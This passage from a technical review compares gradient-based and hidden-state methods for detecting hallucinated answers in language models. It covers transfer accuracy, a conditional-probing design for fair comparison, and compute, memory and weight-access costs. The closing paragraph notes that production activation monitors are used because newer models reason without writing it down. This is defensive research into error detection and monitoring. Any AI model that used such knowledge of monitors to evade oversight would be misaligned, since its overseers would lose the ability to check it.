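AURORA's evaluation is a harder test for gradients because it includes HARP, a hidden-state method. When training and test answers came from the same dataset, HARP had higher balanced accuracy than AURORA in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Averaged over the four datasets, HARP's lead was 1.8 points for Qwen3-8B, 1.4 for Ministral 3 8B and 1.1 for Llama-3-8B, with practically no difference for Gemma 3 12B. AURORA beat the other hidden-state method, ICR Probe, by 3.6 to 5.5 points.

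The results were different on the three datasets not used for training. The table shows the average balanced accuracy on them, in percent, with AURORA first and HARP second.

| Trained on | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 75.0 / 56.5 | 80.1 / 75.5 | 82.3 / 62.7 |
| HotpotQA | 72.2 / 74.3 | 77.4 / 76.5 | 78.2 / 78.8 |
| TriviaQA | 72.6 / 71.3 | 80.1 / 75.9 | 78.2 / 77.5 |
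| SQuAD | 75.4 / 73.0 | 85.8 / 91.1 | 83.3 / 81.3 |

With Gemma 3 12B, AURORA did better for every training dataset, so it led in 13 of the 16 cases. This is the best evidence so far that gradient features can transfer to new data better than activations do.

The two largest leads came from detectors trained on HaluEval, where the false answers are much longer than the true ones. With Llama-3-8B, HARP was 98.7% accurate on HaluEval itself and about 56% accurate elsewhere, as we would expect if it had learned to recognise long answers. HARP may be especially prone to this mistake because it scores an answer by its highest-scoring token, and a longer answer has more chances to produce a high score. With detectors trained on other datasets, the results ranged from a 5-point lead for HARP to a 7-point lead for AURORA.

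Zhang, Zhang and Zheng gave each baseline its best threshold and fixed AURORA's at 0.5, which should have favoured HARP. But they report no margins of error for repeated training runs, so some of the smaller leads could be due to chance. The experiment shows that AURORA often handles a change of dataset better, but the models under test probably did not write the false answers, so it does not show that AURORA would detect a model's own errors better.

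### Probes on more layers

The last layer is probably a poor choice for a probe. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), an automatic search over the layers of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters selected layer 22, some way below the top. Zhang and colleagues removed groups of layers from ICR Probe in a 42-layer model, and performance dropped significantly without layers 15 to 28. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier study in which combining probes on all layers worked best.

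*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) compares a multi-layer probe against linear and nonlinear probes on the last layer, and against the best single attention head, chosen on held-out data. It uses the models' own answers to TriviaQA and other questions. Grad Detect's comparison lacks this kind of design, but *Cross-Layer Attention Probing* has no gradient method among its baselines.

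Comparing results across papers doesn't fill this gap. On TriviaQA, ICR Probe had an AUROC of 0.73 with Llama-3-8B, and HARP had 0.93 with the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. That difference between two activation methods is larger than any difference between Grad Detect and its probe. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, HARP scored 0.93 and Grad Detect 0.86, but the two tests evidently differed a great deal in difficulty. Perplexity, a simple measure of how improbable the text is under the model, scored 0.83 in the HARP experiments and 0.61 in the Grad Detect experiments.

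Part of the difference may come from the labels and the choice of questions. Grad Detect uses a language model to judge the answers, while HARP uses automatic measures of similarity to the reference answer. HARP also samples ten answers to each question and separates the questions the model got right at least once from those it never got right. It trains the detector on three quarters of the first group and tests it on the remaining quarter and all of the second group. Many of the errors in the test therefore come from questions the model never got right, and these errors may be easier to recognise.

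### A fair test

The usual way to compare two kinds of features is to train a separate classifier on each and see which does better. But gradients could do worse than activations overall and still detect errors that activations miss. They could also do better and add nothing once a detector has good activation features. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) address this problem in *Conditional probing*. They train one classifier on the baseline features B joined to the new features G, and another on B joined to a vector of zeros, which keeps the inputs the same size. The contribution of the new features is

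Perf([B; G]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where Perf is performance on held-out examples. If Perf is minus the cross-entropy loss, the difference estimates the information in G that a classifier can use beyond what it already has from B.

A classifier's separate scores on activations and gradients don't show how much the gradients add. Suppose it extracts 0.30 bits from activations and 0.25 bits from gradients. From both together it might extract 0.31 bits, in which case the gradients add almost nothing, or 0.45 bits, in which case they are a valuable addition.

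Hewitt and colleagues used the method to study where language models represent grammar. In the model ELMo, the first contextual layer seemed to contain more usable information about parts of speech than the second, 0.20 bits compared with 0.16. After they accounted for the information already in the word embeddings, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent difference between the layers had come from that information.

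For gradients, the result would depend on what B includes. It should include hidden states from all layers, at the end of the question and at the answer tokens, along with the answer's length and probability. The classifier should combine layers at least as well as Grad Detect's small transformer does. A useful extra control would change Grad Detect's procedure only by replacing each gradient with a hidden state, which would be compared with the average hidden states for correctly and incorrectly answered questions. If this worked equally well, the method's success would come from the comparison with known cases and not from the backward pass.

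The comparison should use the same answers and labels for every detector, with the answers written by the model under test. Human graders should check a sample of the labels, because EPGS's ranking changed with the grading method. The researchers should split the data by question and choose layers, thresholds and stopping points on a validation set, so that no method is tuned on the test answers.

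The probability of the answer affects the size of almost every gradient, so it needs special care. Including it in B may not be enough if the classifier uses it badly, as Grad Detect's probe seems to have done. A second check would compare right and wrong answers within narrow ranges of probability, such as 0.90 to 0.95. If the benefit of gradients disappears there, they were mainly an indirect measure of confidence.

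Such a test could also check whether the advantage of adding G shrinks as the classifier gets larger and has more training examples. The chain rule implies that it should if B contains all the activations that determine the gradient, because the classifier can then learn more of the calculation itself. A large advantage with 1,000 examples and none with 100,000 would mean that gradients reduce the number of labels the classifier needs. If the advantage did not shrink, the first thing to check would be whether B left out some relevant layers or tokens.

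One could test the argument about later layers by running the backward pass through copies of those layers with randomly shuffled weights. The resulting features would have the same format and still contain the original activations, but would no longer reflect how the real layers respond. If they detected errors as well as the real gradients do, the model's later computation would not explain the gradients' success.

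Finally, the researchers should test each trained detector on datasets it was not trained on, because AURORA's advantage over HARP appeared only on new datasets. They should also repeat the whole experiment on several families of models, because Grünefeld and colleagues found that the relation between gradient size and error can reverse from one model to another.

The experiments on EGH and on the gradient norm of Grünefeld and colleagues come closest to measuring what gradients add. In both, adding a gradient feature to a forward-pass feature gave at most a small gain. Neither used activations from all layers as the baseline. Doing so would probably have left even less for the gradients to add.

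## Compute, memory and access costs

Even if gradients help a small detector, using them requires a backward pass on every answer. The resources this takes depend on the number of arithmetic operations, what the software keeps in memory, and how the model generates its text.

### Counting operations

In the forward pass, a model with N weights performs about 2N operations per token, because it uses nearly every weight once, for one multiplication and one addition. A full backward pass takes about 4N operations per token, with about 2N to pass the error δ to the layer below and another 2N to compute the weight gradient δaᵀ. These counts leave out attention's comparisons between tokens, which add little for short texts.

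Suppose a model with 8 billion weights reads a prompt of 200 tokens and writes an answer of 50. A fresh forward pass over all 250 tokens takes 2 × 8 billion × 250 = 4 trillion operations, and a full backward pass takes another 8 trillion, for a total of 12 trillion. A method such as semantic entropy would sample more answers. If the server has cached its work on the prompt, ten more answers add 500 new tokens and take 8 trillion operations. By this count, computing the full gradient takes more operations than sampling ten answers.

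Most detectors can skip part of the backward pass. The pass starts at the output, so it can stop at the lowest layer the detector uses. It also takes about half as many operations in any layer whose weight gradients the detector doesn't need. The table applies both reductions to the same example, for a model with 32 equal layers.

| Calculation | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Forward pass and full backward pass | 12 |
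| Forward pass and weight gradients for the last five layers | 5.3 |
| Two forward passes and two gradients for the last layer (EPGS) | 8.5 |
| Forward pass and gradients for small adapters in every layer (AURORA) | 8 |
| Forward pass and hidden-state gradients in the upper half (SemGrad) | 6 |
| Ten more sampled answers | 8 |

When a detector uses only the last layers, the forward pass accounts for most of the compute. This pass would require no extra compute if the software kept the activations from when the model wrote the answer, but it rarely does.

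### Keeping the activations

Computing a layer's weight gradient, δaᵀ, requires keeping the layer's input activations a until the backward pass reaches that layer. Serving software, which runs a trained model for users, normally discards these activations once the layer has used them. It keeps only the key-value cache, which holds the vectors that attention needs from earlier tokens.

In a model with the dimensions of Llama-3-8B, this cache takes about 0.13 megabytes per token at 16-bit precision, or 33 megabytes for the 250 tokens in the example. The activations for a full backward pass take roughly 5 megabytes per token, or more than a gigabyte for the example. Software can save memory by storing only some activations and recomputing the rest, which requires up to one extra forward pass.

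A full gradient for 8 billion weights also takes up 16 gigabytes of memory, as much as the model itself. A detector that needs only the gradient's norm can add up the squared entries layer by layer and discard each layer's gradient afterwards. Grad Detect also has to store its reference gradients. With the dimensions of Llama-3-8B, each reference would have 1.9 billion entries and take up 3.8 gigabytes, or 0.6 gigabytes if it covered only the last five layers.

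EPGS differentiates only the last block, but it still needs more memory than methods that use only forward passes. Liew and colleagues measured peak memory of 15.59 gigabytes, compared with 13.95 for forward-only methods, on Llama-2-7B, and 18.04 compared with 14.55 on Llama-3-8B. They call the increase marginal, though it is 24% for Llama-3-8B. A full gradient would not have fit next to the model on their 24-gigabyte graphics card.

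### Why more operations can take less time

For each token a language model generates, the GPU has to read all the model's weights from its memory. Eight billion weights at 16-bit precision take up 16 gigabytes. A GPU that reads 2 terabytes per second takes 8 milliseconds to read them, and its arithmetic units are idle for most of that time. A 50-token answer therefore takes 0.4 seconds, and ten answers generated one after another take 4 seconds.

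A gradient method's forward and backward passes process all 250 tokens together, so each time the GPU reads a weight, it can use it for many tokens. At a realistic speed of 150 trillion operations per second, the 12 trillion operations take 0.08 seconds. Computing the gradient is 50 times faster than generating the ten samples, even though it needs 50% more operations.

This advantage shrinks if the GPU generates the ten answers in parallel. It then reads the weights once for all ten, which take about 0.4 seconds together, so the gradient is only five times as fast. A busy server also combines requests from many users. At about 75 simultaneous sequences, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. Beyond that, the number of operations determines the GPU time, and ten samples would use less of it than a full gradient. A speed-up measured on one question at a time is therefore a poor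 guide to GPU time on such a server.

### Measured times

Kamat and colleagues timed Grad Detect with Qwen2.5-3B on an A100 GPU. An ordinary forward pass took 45 milliseconds. Using gradients from all layers brought the total to 92 milliseconds, 2.0 times as long. The backward pass added 38 milliseconds, the comparison with the references added 3, and the classifier added 6. Using gradients from only the last five layers brought the total to 68 milliseconds, 1.5 times as long as the forward pass alone.

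Kamat and colleagues describe these ratios as multiples of normal inference time, but their 45-millisecond baseline appears to cover a single forward pass, while a complete answer requires one for every token. They list 225 milliseconds for five sampled answers and 450 for ten, which are exactly five and ten times the baseline. The ratios therefore exaggerate how much Grad Detect adds to the time for a complete answer, and the comparison with sampling understates Grad Detect's advantage.

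The paper's appendix suggests a much longer running time than its timing table. According to the appendix, processing 1,000 questions with a 3-billion-parameter model takes two to four hours on an A100. This works out to 7.2 to 14.4 seconds per question, at least 78 times the 92 milliseconds in the table. This stage computes two gradients per question instead of one, which explains only a factor of two. Writing large gradients to disk might explain more, but the paper does not discuss the difference.

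Grünefeld and colleagues timed their gradient norm against sampling methods on TruthfulQA, using an H100 GPU. Computing the gradient took 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per question, depending on the model. P(True), for which they sampled five alternative answers, took 3 to 7 seconds, and the two entropy methods, with ten samples each, took 5 to 11 seconds. They report a speed-up of 46 to 107 times.

These times exclude generating the original answer, which every method requires. With Llama 2 7B, semantic entropy took 11.3 seconds, about 94 times as long as the gradient, which took 0.12 seconds. If the original answer took about as long as one of the ten samples, or 1.1 seconds, the totals would be 12.4 and 1.2 seconds, so the user would get a checked answer about ten times sooner with the gradient. Grünefeld and colleagues list their method as needing one backward pass and no additional forward pass,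 which is possible only if the activations are still in memory after the model has written its answer.

Liew and colleagues report total times for EPGS on TriviaQA but not the number of questions, so only the ratios are informative. EPGS took 263 to 294 seconds, depending on the model. That is 2.1 to 2.5 times as long as the entropy methods and about a tenth as long as EigenScore and Effective Rank. The comparison with entropy is hard to interpret because the paper gives one time for all three entropy methods, even though semantic entropy needs several sampled answers and length-normalised entropy does not.

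They also report that long answers slow EPGS less than they slow the entropy methods. With Llama-3-8B, EPGS took 27% longer on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA, while the entropy methods took 91% longer. They credit the entity mask, but it does not shorten the text the model processes. A simpler explanation is that EPGS processes the tokens of a finished answer in parallel. The two datasets may also have contributed different numbers of questions.

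AURORA has the least clear cost. Zhang, Zhang and Zheng report that the singular value decomposition took 649 minutes with 128 components and 1,037 minutes with 256. They do not say which model or hardware they used, or whether the time covers anything besides the decomposition. The method decomposes the model's weights, which are the same for every question, so it should only need to do this once per model and save the result. If the 649 minutes covered the 224 main weight matrices of a model like Llama-3-8B, each matrix would have taken almost three minutes. If they repeated the work for each of the 10,000 examples in a dataset, each example would have taken 3.9 seconds.

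For each answer, AURORA runs a forward and a backward pass, then projects every changed weight matrix onto the saved components. Done directly, the projection takes about 256 operations per weight, or about 2 trillion for 8 billion weights. The paper doesn't report the time per answer.

### The cost of attribution

Tracing an answer to its training data takes far more compute, because it also requires gradients for the training examples. EK-FAC fits the curvature once and needs only a sample of the data to do so. The software for *Concept Influence* (2026) uses 5,000 training examples for this fit by default and saves the result to disk for later runs.

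*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) notes that this initial computation is worthwhile only if many influence scores are needed. Its alternative samples weights near the trained ones and measures how the losses on different texts vary together. On the largest models tested, this was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of GPU memory. But the test covered only 400 training sequences and 18 queries, which favours a method without a large initial computation.

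After computing the curvature, one can either recompute the training gradients for each search or store them. Recomputing them for 10 million passages of 500 tokens, with a model of 8 billion weights, takes 240 million trillion operations. At 150 trillion operations per second, a single GPU would need about 19 days. Questions that arrive together can share the same scan, which reduces the computation per question.

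Storing complete gradients is impractical. Even for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, one training example's gradient takes 162 megabytes at half precision, according to *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026). At that size, gradients for the 365 million passages that Chang and colleagues searched would take 59 petabytes. The paper's compression method keeps about one bit per projected value. At 384 kilobytes per example, it predicted the effects of retraining almost as well as uncompressed K-FAC, and the same collection would take 140 terabytes. TrackStar's 65,536 numbers per passage would take 48 terabytes at 16-bit precision.

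A storage system that delivers 5 gigabytes per second needs 2.7 hours to read 48 terabytes. *LoRIF* (2026), which stores gradients in a compressed low-rank form, therefore includes loading time in its reported search times and spreads it over batches of 487 or 1,000 queries.

Better software and compression can make attribution much faster. *dattri-LLM* (2026) timed the attribution of 64 queries on one B200 GPU with 183 gigabytes of memory. On two smaller models, its version of EK-FAC was about ten times as fast as the one in Bergson, an existing library. On OLMo-3-7B, compressing each side of the gradient to 64 dimensions made this version 27 times as fast but lowered its accuracy score from 0.40 to 0.30.

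### Probes and observer models

A probe adds almost no computation. A linear probe on a hidden vector with 4,096 entries takes about 8,000 operations, compared with trillions for a gradient. The server only has to copy the vector before discarding it.

More elaborate activation methods still add little time. With Qwen3-14B on an A100, the detector in *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) added 0.013 seconds per question, or 2%, to a generation time of about 0.64 seconds. These times come from batches of 256 questions, so they reflect a busy server better than the timings of most gradient methods do.

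The detector in *Grounding Probes* (2026) doesn't need access to the model that wrote the answer. Instead, a second model, the observer, processes the finished text, and a probe takes the observer's hidden states as input. The observer's forward pass took 60 to 198 milliseconds on an A100, depending on the observer's size. This is much longer than an ordinary probe takes and in the same range as the gradient times above.

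### Access to the weights

Kamat et al. and Liew et al. both list the need for access to the weights as a limitation. A customer who uses a model through a company's interface receives text and perhaps some probabilities, which are not enough to run a backward pass. The company could run the detector itself, or the customer could compute gradients in an open model that reads the answer, as EGH did with ChatGPT's text. But the open model's gradients would not directly measure the uncertainty of the model that wrote the answer.

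Many people run open models in quantised form, which stores each weight in as few as 4 bits. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values before rescaling, so it can't be changed by the tiny amounts that a derivative describes. Software can convert the weights back to ordinary numbers and differentiate those, but common 4-bit libraries pass the error through the quantised matrices without computing gradients for them. A norm over "all weights" may therefore leave out most of the model. Grünefeld and colleagues, who tested quantised models, add that the scale of the weights and therefore the gradient norm vary between quantisation schemes, so a threshold chosen for the original model may not work for its quantised version.

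Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. The operation count depends on the weights that a token uses, so a model with 100 billion weights that uses 8 billion per token still needs about 12 trillion operations in the example, but memory has to hold all 100 billion weights. The gradient is also zero for any expert that no token used. Two questions could therefore have nearly perpendicular gradients just because they went to different experts, which might mislead a detector that compares gradient directions. Kamat and colleagues tested only dense models and leave open whether their method works for mixtures of experts.

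### Long answers

The number of operations needed to compute a gradient grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text, but memory can run out first. At 5 megabytes per token, the activations for a 10,000-token answer from an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 50 gigabytes, three times as much as the weights. The key-value cache for the same answer takes 1.3 gigabytes. To use less memory, a detector would have to recompute activations or use only the last few layers.

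A single gradient produces only one score for the whole answer. To find which of 20 claims is false, a detector would need a separate gradient for each claim, which takes 20 backward passes, although these could share one forward pass. A probe can score every token during the original forward pass.

### Use in practice

Serving software such as vLLM doesn't run the backward passes that EPGS needs. An operator would probably run a second copy of the model for the gradients, with its own memory and a fresh forward pass for every answer. This weakens Liew and colleagues' argument that EPGS is easier to deploy than dropout because dropout changes the forward pass and breaks the serving software's optimisations.

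Computing full gradients only for suspicious answers would reduce the average compute. In the example, if a score that takes little compute selected one answer in ten, the average would fall from 12 trillion operations to 1.2 trillion. But if that score were the model's own confidence, the selection would leave out confident errors, which a gradient would have to catch to justify the extra compute. A random sample would avoid this bias but leave most answers unchecked.

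Reliability is an obstacle as well as speed. Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that their results vary too much between models and test samples for anyone to rely on the score for individual answers.

Monitors that read activations are closer to practical use. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating internal activity into text. Its interpretability team considers such monitors increasingly urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so their text reveals less. The team does not yet consider the monitors reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
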